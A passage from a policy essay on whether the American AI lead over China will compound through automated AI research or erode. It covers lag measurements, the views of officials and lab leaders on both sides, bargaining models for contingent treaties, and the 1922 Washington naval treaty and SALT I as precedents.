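| Chinese progress after American companies tighten access | Slows a little, then recovers | Slows and does not recover | Not before 2027 |
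| The speed of Chinese companies' own research | Rises about as much as American research | Rises much less | Only indirectly |

#### The lag as progress speeds up

Because the lag swings so much between releases, the best comparison is between record-breaking Chinese models on the day each came out. By Raschka's figures, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. This fits a fading lead better than a growing one, but three models make a short series.

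Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the Progress Index, on November 9, 2026. If Chinese developers stay about three months behind, they should have a public model with that score by mid-February 2027. If they lag by seven months, the average Epoch AI has found, they should have one by June. If they still have none in early 2028, the lag will have passed 14 months, the longest that Epoch AI has recorded. Readers can follow this in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, which charts the index by country.

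Researchers could also look for acceleration in each country's scores separately. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* proposes treating acceleration in capability scores as a sign that AI is automating AI research, and tests the idea on simulated data. Acceleration in the American scores alone would point to compounding.

#### Reproduction times

To measure how long China takes to match an American ability, researchers have to choose the ability before they know how long that will take. Otherwise they can easily pick cases that China matched quickly. The exploit-writing tasks in the joint assessment are a suitable test. The best American models gained complete control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The institutes could repeat the test on each new Chinese model and record when one first reaches 20.

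Another measure is the length of task a model can complete half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones on this measure. But the task length open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

That extrapolation is rather optimistic about the follower, but it is still informative to know which group is improving faster. If the lead began to compound, closed models would start to improve faster than open ones and would then have the shorter doubling time. Open models are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese ones here, since the best American open model was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in December.

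#### Progress after access tightens

To judge how Anthropic's stronger defences against distillation affect the next generation of Chinese models, researchers should track how fast Chinese scores rise rather than the lag. If American companies speed up at the same time, the lag will grow even if the defences have no effect.

The best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index rose from 139.3 in January 2025 to 145.3 in September, or about 9 points a year. If the pace fell well below usual after access to American models tightened, that would suggest that Chinese developers had depended on those models. If it soon recovered, that would suggest that they had found substitutes.

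McGuire cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If Washington cut off such chips while American companies cut off distillation, and Chinese progress then slowed, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. The clearest test would be a Chinese company that lost access to American models but kept the same computing power.

#### The follower's own research speed

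Outsiders know least about how fast Chinese companies' own research is going. METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, but there is no comparable finding for a Chinese company. Chinese developers do publish enough about their models for Epoch AI to estimate the computing power that went into them, so outsiders can measure that pace indirectly.

According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek used about 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train R1, released in January 2025. Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. With almost the same computing power, Kimi K2 Thinking scored nearly 6 points higher. The confidence intervals for the two scores do not overlap, so the improvement is probably real, and it must have come mostly from better methods and data.

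A series of such comparisons would show whether Chinese methods are improving faster as AI takes over more of the research, but not where the methods came from. Some of the 6 points may have come from published American research or from training on American models' outputs. A government trying to predict what happens after a cutoff would need to know how many of them did.

Computing power also limits how far Chinese companies can automate their research. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, so their real share may be higher. If Chinese research sped up as much as American research despite having less computing power, that would be strong evidence against compounding.

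### Why the record before research automation says little

The Chinese lag fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about four months in January 2025. It fell even though progress at the frontier had, by Epoch AI's measure, almost doubled in speed in April 2024.

People who expect a lead to fade can fairly cite this as a case in which the leader sped up and the follower kept pace. But the leader sped up largely because of reasoning models, an idea that DeepSeek reproduced within months. If a leader instead speeds up because its newest models do its research, a follower would need equally capable models and enough chips to run them, and knowing how the leader did it would help much less.

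A lead also had little chance to compound through AI research while people did nearly all of that research, so both forecasts would have predicted a steady lag from 2023 to 2025. METR dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration to around October 2025. Evidence that could help decide between the forecasts begins then, and Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries covers only about two months after that.

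The measurements from 2026 do not show a longer lag. McGuire's estimate of six to eight months is close to the earlier average, and Raschka's figures are lower. This counts against the idea that the leader has already escaped, but only weakly against compounding in general. Even if the leader alone had moved to the faster pace in October 2025, a seven-month lag would have grown to only about nine months a year later. The release of a single Chinese model can change the measured lag by more than this increase of about two months.

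After a second year, the lag would be about 15 months. That is longer than any lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023, and too long for the timing of one release to explain.

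## What American and Chinese decision-makers and experts expect

Until the lag has clearly lengthened or shortened, governments have to judge which forecast is right. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Feldman argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that confident policy advice usually rests on an unstated judgment of this kind. People who want Washington to concentrate on the most advanced models assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy, while those who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

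Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether catching up will be easy or hard, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. They treat a permanent lead as the extreme case of "hard to catch up" and don't assume it will happen.

Their answers also affect what they think of a treaty. If superintelligence is possible, China is racing and catching up is hard, they expect any agreement on mutual restraint to be fragile, because each side could gain so much by breaking it. If catching up is easy, a deal would still be hard to enforce but might be more viable, since both governments would fear the technology reaching terrorists and rogue states. If catching up is hard and China isn't racing, the United States could slow down by itself.

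Sullivan and Feldman's essay is about Washington's uncertainty, but Beijing has to make the same guesses. They acknowledge that China's decision to race will depend partly on how hard Beijing thinks it is to catch up. American officials therefore need to forecast the gap and estimate what Chinese officials expect it to be.

### Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, has argued that a lead in AI could compound. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. If China could not get that many, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. He wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", but he thought it unclear whether the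 American monopoly would last.

If China did get the chips, Amodei did not expect a stable balance. He thought China could direct more talent and money to military uses of AI, and that its large industrial base might then help it take a commanding lead. An American government that shares this view will expect less than an even share if its lead erodes, so it has a strong reason to keep its lead.

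In the same essay, Amodei wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the method was new and still cheap, and he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. Almost two years later, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek were all still releasing strong reasoning models.

Anthropic argues that Chinese AI companies have stayed close to American ones through smuggled chips, access to American computing power in foreign data centres, and distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, which covers a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei would have 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In it, Anthropic says the main task for the United States is to decide "not to make it easier for the CCP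 [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". An automated summary, *Compute Access Emerges As The Decisive Bottleneck In US-China Frontier AI Competition* (2026), puts the lead that tighter controls could secure at 12 to 24 months by 2028.

This forecast is hard to refute, because its supporters can always blame a narrow gap on weak enforcement. A fair test would need a few years in which Washington closed most of the loopholes.

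By September 2026 Amodei had become more confident that AI was speeding up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had been "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Amodei wanted developers to slow down and argued that they could do so without giving up the American lead. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that, under the limit Amodei set, companies in democracies can slow only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects.

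*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" and calls for coordination with China while keeping export controls. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a 60- to 90-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

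Whether the legal wait would fit within Amodei's limit depends on how he measures the lead. If the wait applied to two models a year and each day of waiting set American companies back a day, they would lose four to six months a year. That is most of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, so a second year of waiting would eliminate the rest of that lead. If Chinese companies would instead need 11 months to reach the current American level, as scaling01 estimated in the summer, the lead would allow somewhat more waiting.

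Amodei also expects particular abilities to spread fast. gentic.news quotes a prediction that China would match Anthropic's Mythos within 12 months. A lead could still compound, because the leader may have something far better by then.

### What American officials have said

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told the Wall Street Journal in April 2026 that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over". In June, he called a Chinese lead the biggest risk that AI poses to America (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away from the United States in AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

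These remarks are about how much a lead would be worth, not when China might pull ahead or how likely that is. They suggest that Bessent thinks a country can gain a permanent lead, which is close to the compounding forecast, although he worries about China, which is now behind.

A week after the September remark, Bessent described one way the United States loses some of its lead. He told Congress that Chinese companies distil closed American models, according to Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks had also warned in June that China was eroding the lead, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*.

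President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI leadership as a central contest with China and wants little regulation so that the United States can stay dominant. This position is compatible with either forecast, since a president could oppose a slowdown because he expects the lead to grow and doesn't want to give it up, or because he expects it to fade and doesn't want China to overtake the United States.

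The administration has nevertheless opened talks. In November Bessent described a dialogue with Beijing on "super intelligence", in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing models and communicate about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side has committed to slowing down.

### Americans who expect China to keep up

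Many American analysts doubt that any lead will last. Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, thinks many American leaders want a breakaway lead that would extend American power, though they often don't say so. He considers such a lead unlikely for either country because it would require a breakthrough that its owner could defend, and China has become an "aggressive fast follower" that trails by months at a fraction of the cost.

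Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, goes further in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, denying that the race has a finish line. He expects AGI to be a changing collection of systems that competitors "can and will replicate", and writes that a decisive strategic advantage "may just be a mirage". Meanwhile, he argues, China is gaining from using cheaper models in its factories and selling them abroad. He also expects chip restrictions to speed up China's search for alternatives. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) had already warned that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress.

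The AI Futures Project, also American, expects the opposite result because of its timetable. Its *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will come in 2027 and 2028, when China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, will still be behind. If American enforcement stays mediocre, China might produce large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s.

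Graylin and the AI Futures Project could agree that China will eventually make good chips and still disagree about whether the chips will come in time. Chips made in 2032 would keep China close if AI research speeds up gradually over 15 years, but would come too late if most of the acceleration happens by 2028. Graylin's evidence that Chinese models have recently kept up doesn't show which is more likely, because it comes from a period when people still did most of the research.

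### Chinese policy and the heads of Chinese laboratories

China's official policy emphasizes using AI throughout the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) contrasts Americans who think the first self-improving model could bring an enormous strategic advantage with Chinese experts, who tend to see AI as "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon".

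Chinese leaders could pursue a policy of wide use and still believe that a lead in AI compounds. They may lack the chips to act on that belief, or they may expect to copy breakthroughs cheaply once the Americans have made them, a possibility that Sullivan and Feldman consider. Some Chinese advisers also take the dangers of rapid progress seriously. At an event in the US Capitol in April 2026, Xue Lan, who advises the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down.

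Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave a more detailed forecast at a private meeting with investors in May 2026. An institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript for Li and Wen's (2026) article, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in a closed meeting lasting 3 hours and 44 minutes?"). But the Chinese news site Huxiu, which published a version, warns that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Software transcribed the recording without separating the speakers, so individual words and numbers may be wrong.

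In the transcript, Liang describes AI progress as a staircase. Reasoning was one step, agents are the current one, and the next is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training. After that, according to Phoenix Technology's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng's 30,000-character funding meeting: the key lines"), Liang expects AI to be able to develop its own next version. He has made this recursive self-improvement part of the plan for his company, one of China's best-known laboratories.

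Liang put China 12 to 18 months behind the United States and said it was catching up while using a twentieth of the computing power. He thought China could overcome its disadvantages in talent and software with time. He considered computing power the core problem, with factory output the bottleneck for Chinese-made chips. Anthropic's paper also identifies chip supply as China's weakness, but it forecasts that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia, whereas Liang saw a historic opportunity for Chinese chips.

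DeepSeek also plans to publish its strongest models. Liang told the investors that any company trying to keep the benefits of AI to itself would be left behind by history. Someone who expected the first company with a self-improving system to win everything would be unlikely to give that system away. The plan fits better with a belief that knowledge will spread anyway, though publishing also helps a company with few chips attract researchers and users.

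### Chinese writers on recursive self-improvement

Chinese writers disagree about AI self-improvement much as American ones do. Xu Liang (2026), in *RSI递归自进化* ("Recursive self-improvement"), describes the mainstream belief that the first company to achieve such self-improvement will leave its rivals behind permanently. Sceptics reply that intelligence improves along an S-shaped curve, so progress will flatten until someone finds a new principle, and more chips alone will not help. Xu thinks AI still lacks "taste", a feel for which research directions are worth pursuing.

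Wang Lingyi (2026), in *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* ("Recursive self-improvement: how far has AI got?"), reviews the experiments published by late November. Wang counts an AI system as improving itself only if it keeps the changes and uses them to make further improvements. Some systems can already do parts of this. One agent system, ELITE, raised its score on a difficult programming test from 60.0 to 85.6 percent by changing the software around its model, but not the model itself. In another experiment, a model with 27 billion weights edited those weights directly. It improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on new mathematics problems, but the method failed on smaller models or damaged them.

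Wang concludes that nobody has fully automated AI self-improvement. People are still closely involved. At Google, AI writes more than three quarters of new production code, but only 11.9 percent of code changes go through with little human interaction. Cost is also an obstacle. In one study, checking whether changes had worked accounted for between 75 and 94 percent of the cost of self-improvement. If checking remains this expensive, self-improvement will favour whoever has the most chips, which for now is the United States.

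In December 2026, the entrepreneur Qi made the clearest Chinese argument that the American lead might compound. Qi argued that Chinese models could previously learn more from a stronger American model, so each American advance helped China follow. Now diffusion to rivals may be weakening while the feedback inside the leading companies is strengthening. If both trends continue, China's lag of a few months could become a lasting difference in research speed.

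Qi cautions that nobody has yet shown such a difference, let alone that America will lead permanently. So far, outsiders can barely measure either trend.

Still, Qi's change of mind suggests that evidence from one country can change forecasts in the other. Qi says that until 2026 some people in China's AI industry expected basic models to become a commodity and competition to move to applications. METR's study of Anthropic helped persuade Qi, a Chinese entrepreneur, that the competition may work differently from now on.

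Huang Ping took a gloomy view in July in *中美AI差距仍在扩大，但这是一场中国不能出局的淘汰赛* ("The US-China AI gap is still widening, but this is a knockout contest China cannot drop out of") (Huang, 2026). Huang accepts that American and Chinese models have become closer in ability, but denies that this has made the competition even. Huang also argues that the competition directly affects how much freedom China has on its most important questions of sovereignty.

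### How the positions combine

Each forecast has supporters in both countries, so "the American view" and "the Chinese view" are simplifications. The table pairs some of these forecasts and gives the result of each pairing in the simple two-period bargaining model.

| | A Chinese side that expects erosion, like Liang on the most natural reading | A Chinese side that expects compounding, as Qi would if current trends continue |
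|---|---|---|
| An American side that expects compounding, like the AI Futures Project, or Amodei if export controls hold | No deal | A deal that strongly favours the United States |
| An American side that expects erosion, like Drexel or Graylin | A roughly even deal | The widest range of possible deals |

The same two countries could fall into any of the four cells, depending on whose advice their leaders take. They could also move between cells without new research. If Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, Amodei would expect the American lead to shrink and would belong in the bottom row.

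Bessent does not fit the table, because he seems to fear that the American lead will erode and that a Chinese lead will then become permanent. In the bargaining model, a leader who thought this likely would accept modest terms to stop the race. Bessent instead wants to race harder, which makes sense if he thinks the United States will stay ahead as long as it makes the effort. A government that warns of defeat may therefore privately expect to win.

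### What public statements reveal about private forecasts

All these people have reasons to make their claims, whether or not they believe them. Amodei wants export controls, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models. Graylin observes that the loudest believers in a decisive advantage are AI companies and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more public money. Amodei has called for stricter laws, so the point about regulation does not fit him well. Liang was speaking to investors, and telling them that chips are the main problem gives them a reason to pay for more chips.

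*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, accused Amodei of openly trying to widen the American lead. These complaints suggest that chip restrictions could work, but only weakly, because Beijing would object to them even if it expected to catch up anyway.

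A statement is weak evidence of what a speaker believes if he would probably have made it anyway. Suppose an analyst thinks an American official is equally likely to expect the lead to grow or to fade. If the official would promise lasting leadership 90 percent of the time when he expects it to grow and 80 percent of the time when he expects it to fade, the promise raises the analyst's estimate that he expects growth from 50 percent to only 53 percent. An awkward admission is stronger evidence. Suppose the analyst also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a Chinese official believes the gap is growing. If that official would admit it 20 percent of the time when he believed it and 2 percent of the time when he did not, an admission would raise the analyst's estimate to 91 percent.

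Few statements about the gap between American and Chinese AI are awkward for the speaker to make. Huang's warning that the gap is widening is also an argument for China to try harder, and Americans who warn that it is closing are often asking for tighter controls.

Objections to a treaty can reveal more about what officials expect. Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese officials are wary of deals that might lock China into second-tier status. A country that expected to fall further behind would have less to fear from such a deal, so this worry suggests that the officials expect China to catch up. However, Zhao also traces the worry to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century, and officials with that history in mind might distrust such a deal whatever they expected from AI.

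Governments' actions are sometimes better evidence than their statements, because acting means giving something up. Graylin reports that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying them. Remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that Nvidia had sold none by the spring of 2026. Washington is unlikely to have allowed the sales, or Beijing to have held up the purchases, if it was convinced that chips would soon decide a permanent winner. But both may have had other reasons, such as Nvidia's revenue for Washington and protecting Huawei for Beijing.

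## Terms both sides can accept without agreeing on the forecast

In the two-period model, a leader that expects to hold 80 points later and a follower that expects to hold 50 cannot agree on any fixed division. They can agree if the division depends on which of them turns out to be right. Each then gets good terms in the future it expects and accepts worse terms in the future it thinks unlikely, so their disagreement makes this kind of deal easier to reach.

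### A split that depends on the gap

Suppose a treaty sets a review date in five years, when testers will measure the capability gap. If the gap is wide, the leader gets 76 of the 100 points at stake. If it is narrow, each side gets 50. Both sides sign because each expects to do better than it would by waiting. The leader is sure the gap will be wide, so it expects 76, more than the 72 it could get by waiting. The follower is sure the gap will be narrow, so it expects 50, more than the 45 it could get by waiting.

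The two sides don't have to be certain about their forecasts. Suppose the leader puts the chance of a wide gap at 90 percent and the follower puts it at 20 percent. Waiting is then worth 69.3 points to the leader and 39.6 to the follower. These add up to about 109, so every fixed split still fails. By their own estimates, the contingent split is worth 73.4 to the leader and 44.8 to the follower. Each side does better than by waiting, so both still sign.

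Yildiz (2002), in *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, proved a general version of this result. In the model, two people each own an asset that will pay out once, on a fixed date, and evidence about the payouts arrives gradually until then. Both dislike risk, and they may disagree about what the evidence will show. Agreeing at once is always an equilibrium if they can write contracts that depend on every event that affects the payouts or that they disagree about. The models in which optimism causes delay, including Yildiz's own, assume that the two sides cannot write such contracts.

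In one of Yildiz's examples, two owners each hold an asset, and each is certain that the first piece of news will favour their own. The favoured asset will pay 16, and the other will pay 9 or nothing, with equal chances. Each owner values money by its square root, so keeping an asset that pays 16 is worth 4. If the owners can trade only fixed fractions of the assets for a fixed sum, they find no trade worth making today. One of them also expects to profit by selling insurance to the other after the news, which would raise the value of waiting to 4.24, so they wait. But a contract that gives both assets to whichever owner the news favours is worth 4.5 to each of them, so they would sign it immediately.

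Waiting is harmful in this model even though the assets lose no value, because nobody will take the losing side of a bet once the evidence is out. *Waiting to Persuade* found the opposite effect, in which the prospect of evidence gave both sides a reason to hold out.

The result depends on several conditions that an AI treaty might not meet. It assumes that neither bargainer has private information, but if Washington offered a generous bet on a wide gap, Beijing might suspect that American companies had something impressive they hadn't released. Offers must also expire before the evidence arrives. If an offer stays open, the other side can wait for the result and accept only if it has already won, so nobody makes a serious offer. Yildiz also assumes that the loser will honour the contract, which states cannot take for granted.

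### What the treaty would have to enforce and measure

At the review, either government can leave the treaty and go back to racing. If racing would waste a tenth of whatever each could win, both will stay only if the leader's share is between 72 and 82 when the gap is wide, and between 45 and 55 when it is narrow. These ranges are the same as when the governments share a forecast. The agreed shares, 76 for a wide gap and 50 for a narrow one, fall within them.

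A treaty whose shares varied more widely would fail. If the leader's share were 95 with a wide gap and 30 with a narrow one, both sides would like the treaty even more when they signed it, but the side whose forecast proved wrong would abandon it at the review. Without a court to enforce it, a contingent treaty can therefore do little more than adjust the shares to match the balance of power.

Even the modest bet requires a leader that is far ahead to accept 76 when it could get 80 by continuing to race. It will do so only as long as it would lose at least 4 points by breaking the treaty. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might lose almost nothing by breaking it, and a follower that fears this should put little value on the leader's promise.

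The two sides must also agree on what counts as a wide gap. Suppose the treaty sets the threshold at 12 points on Epoch AI's index. If both sides improved at twice their recent pace, a steady seven-month lag would equal about 16 points, and the leader would receive the larger share even though the follower was no more months behind than before. A threshold in months would avoid this problem, but the measured lag can change sharply when a single Chinese model is released.

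With a single threshold, a testing error of one point could also shift the leader's share of what is at stake by 26 points. A sliding scale would reduce this risk. If the leader's share rose steadily from 50 at a gap of 5 points to 76 at a gap of 18, the same error would shift it by only 2.

The harder problem is that the terms give both sides a reason to race before the review. The leader would speed up its research and guard its methods more closely, and the follower would have reason to distil the leader's models and steal as much as it could. A treaty that froze AI development on both sides would remove the incentive to race, but it would also freeze the gap, so the review would no longer show whose forecast had been right.

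Negotiators could instead tie the terms to something that lasts throughout the treaty and is harder to fake, such as the number of working chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but each government would have to let foreigners into its data centres. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that doing research on verification now could reduce such burdens and security worries before any treaty exists. Harack is less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons, where the political barriers are severe.

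### Other ways to live with the disagreement

Other terms protect the two sides in different ways.

| Term | Protection it offers | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio of chips | The follower against compounding, the leader against erosion | A count that both trust, of something that largely determines power |
| Short treaty, then renegotiation | Whichever side expects to grow stronger, against being stuck with today's terms | A balance that does not shift too far before renewal |
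| Limit triggered by an event | Both sides, against runaway self-improvement | A test that detects the event early enough |
| Benefits delivered early | The follower, against a leader that wins and keeps everything | Benefits that the leader cannot take back |
| Trade in future power | The side that expects to grow weaker | Capabilities that one side can give up and the other can check |

A fixed ratio does not by itself satisfy two sides whose demands add up to 117. The leader expects its lead to grow and the follower expects to catch up, so both want compensation for giving up those gains. Ratios are more useful for governments that share a forecast, or that fear the race enough to set their forecasts aside. The treaty then lasts because the ratio keeps either side from growing strong enough to reopen it.

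A short treaty suits the blocked case because both governments expect their position to improve with time, so both welcome an early chance to ask for more. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Barbara Koremenos (2001) modelled agreements whose benefits might turn out to be unevenly divided. The more uncertain states are about the division, the more they gain from a limited term followed by renegotiation. They gain less when unrelated events make it hard to tell how the agreement is working. One of Koremenos's cases is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term because some states without nuclear weapons would not accept an unlimited commitment. After 25 years of experience with the treaty, its members made it permanent in 1995.

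A treaty should last long enough for test scores to give useful evidence of whether the AI gap is widening or narrowing. Six months would be too short, because the scores are noisy and both forecasts predict similar results in the first few months. But a ten-year treaty might outlast the balance of power it was based on. And if the evidence at renewal changed nobody's mind, the two sides would make the same conflicting demands again.

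A government that doubts an event will happen can expect to lose little by agreeing to a limit that only takes effect if it does. Suppose both sides must stop training stronger models once AI systems can produce their own successors without people. A government that puts the chance of this at 5 percent, and would lose 20 points by stopping, expects to lose 1 point by signing. The bets described above can also use triggers, with each government making a promise it expects never to have to keep. Washington might promise to lift its chip controls if the gap fell below 3 points, and Beijing might promise to accept a smaller share of the world's chips if the gap rose above 20.

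Detecting self-improvement in time would be difficult. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, to estimate how much Anthropic's research had sped up. If progress were several times faster, such a study could finish after the event it was meant to detect.

If the leader delivers benefits early, the follower doesn't have to rely on a promise the leader might later break. Access to a model gives the follower little security, since the leader can switch it off. Chips on the follower's own territory are safer for the follower, but they would also speed up its research, so a leader that fears its lead will fade would be helping the follower catch up.

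#### Bargaining over power itself

In Fearon's model, a declining state fights because it cannot trust a rising rival to stay generous. Chadefaux (2011) asks in *Bargaining over power* why the rising state does not give up some of its future strength.

Suppose two states share a territory that yields 1 unit in each of two periods. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 10 percent chance tomorrow. The winner keeps everything for both periods, and war costs each state 0.1. War today is therefore worth 1.3 to the declining state. It fights because peace would give it at most 1.2, made up of the whole territory today and 0.2 tomorrow.

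If the rising state gives up enough weapons to keep the odds at 70 percent, the declining state can count on at least 0.6 tomorrow and needs only 0.7 today. The rising state gets 0.3 today and up to 0.4 tomorrow, more than the 0.5 it could expect from war. Chadefaux proves that war never happens in this kind of model if the two states can bargain over the resources that determine their power, no matter how large or fast the shift would otherwise be.

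The proof assumes that both states know how power would shift. It shows how governments that share a forecast can overcome the problem of broken promises, but not what governments with different forecasts would concede to each other. Chadefaux also describes obstacles that matter for AI. A state cannot hand back knowledge or experience. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided, so the rising state may have to concede too much or too little. And a rising state that cares less about the future than its rival may refuse to give up enough now.

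Chadefaux considers knowledge a smaller obstacle than it appears, because knowledge needs material resources to produce power. Suppose power is the square root of the product of chips and know-how. If the leader's know-how is four times as good, the follower can match its power with four times as many chips. Negotiators could in principle offset a lead in algorithms this way, though they would first have to agree on its size.

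Another difficulty is that the same resources may produce both wealth and power. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. The problem is acute for chips, since the same data centre can serve customers and train a military model on the same day.

### The Washington naval treaty, 1922

The Washington naval conference of 1921–22 set fixed ratios between the navies of rivals who largely agreed about the future. Britain had the largest navy, but Chadefaux explains that it would soon have fallen behind the United States, which had a richer economy and had announced plans for a navy "second to none". Japan was also expanding its fleet.

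The treaty limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The United States agreed to destroy more than two dozen ships, some of them still under construction.

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed to base the ratios on existing strength, but American experts also counted partly built ships, which brought expected future strength into the ratios. Japanese experts objected. By their count, Japan already had 70 percent of American strength, more than the 60 percent Hughes offered.

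Japan's delegates expected the American advantage in shipbuilding to last, but disagreed about what followed from it. The historian Sadao Asada describes the dispute in *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006). Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, thought Japan could not afford to compete and would end up further behind without a treaty. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, replied that a country able to build so quickly in wartime needed fewer ships in peacetime, so Japan had to have at least 70 percent. The minister won, and Japan accepted 60 percent in return for a promise that the United States would not add fortifications in Guam or the Philippines, which made Japan much safer in its own waters.

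The American lead was less certain than it looked from Tokyo, because Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships. Hughes was partly trading away a fleet that the United States might never have finished. He also had an advantage in the negotiations, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions and knew that Japan would accept 60 percent if pressed.

The treaty had both a ratio and a limited term. Article 21 called for a new conference after eight years to consider technical developments, and any party could end the treaty at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice. The limits on capital ships held until the end of 1936. But the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, which could each weigh up to 10,000 tons, and the powers began competing in those instead. Japan gave notice in December 1934. By then, opponents of the 60 percent ratio within its navy had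 gained the upper hand.

In the two-period model, the negotiation resembles the case in which both sides expect compounding, where a deal is possible on terms that favour the side with the better prospects. American industrial capacity did prove lasting, as the war in the Pacific showed. The nearest equivalent in AI is the American advantage in chips, which also depends on political decisions in Washington. Large data centres, like battleships, take a long time to build and are hard to hide. But a rival can copy some of an AI model's abilities by asking it questions, which was not possible with a battleship. Liang Wenfeng's investors also heard a far more confident forecast than Katō Tomosaburō gave Tokyo.

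### Multiple-warhead missiles and SALT I, 1972

The United States led in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) and left them unlimited in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States began flight tests in August 1968 and deployed its first such missiles in June 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested any.

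In the spring of 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed limits on MIRVs that suited its own position. The American proposal banned testing and deployment, which would have stopped the Soviet programme before its first test, when the Americans had already done much of their testing. It also required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet proposal banned production and deployment but allowed testing, so Soviet engineers could have caught up. Neither side accepted the other's terms.

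The Interim Agreement of May 1972 therefore froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States. In June, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, reassured members of Congress that "we have a big advantage in warheads".

American officials generally expected the Soviet Union to develop MIRVs eventually. The dispute was over how much a temporary lead was worth. The Pentagon wanted to keep the lead while it lasted, and supporters of the agreement could cite the lead as compensation for the extra Soviet launchers. Critics warned that MIRVs would end up favouring the Soviet Union, whose larger missiles could carry more warheads. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment.

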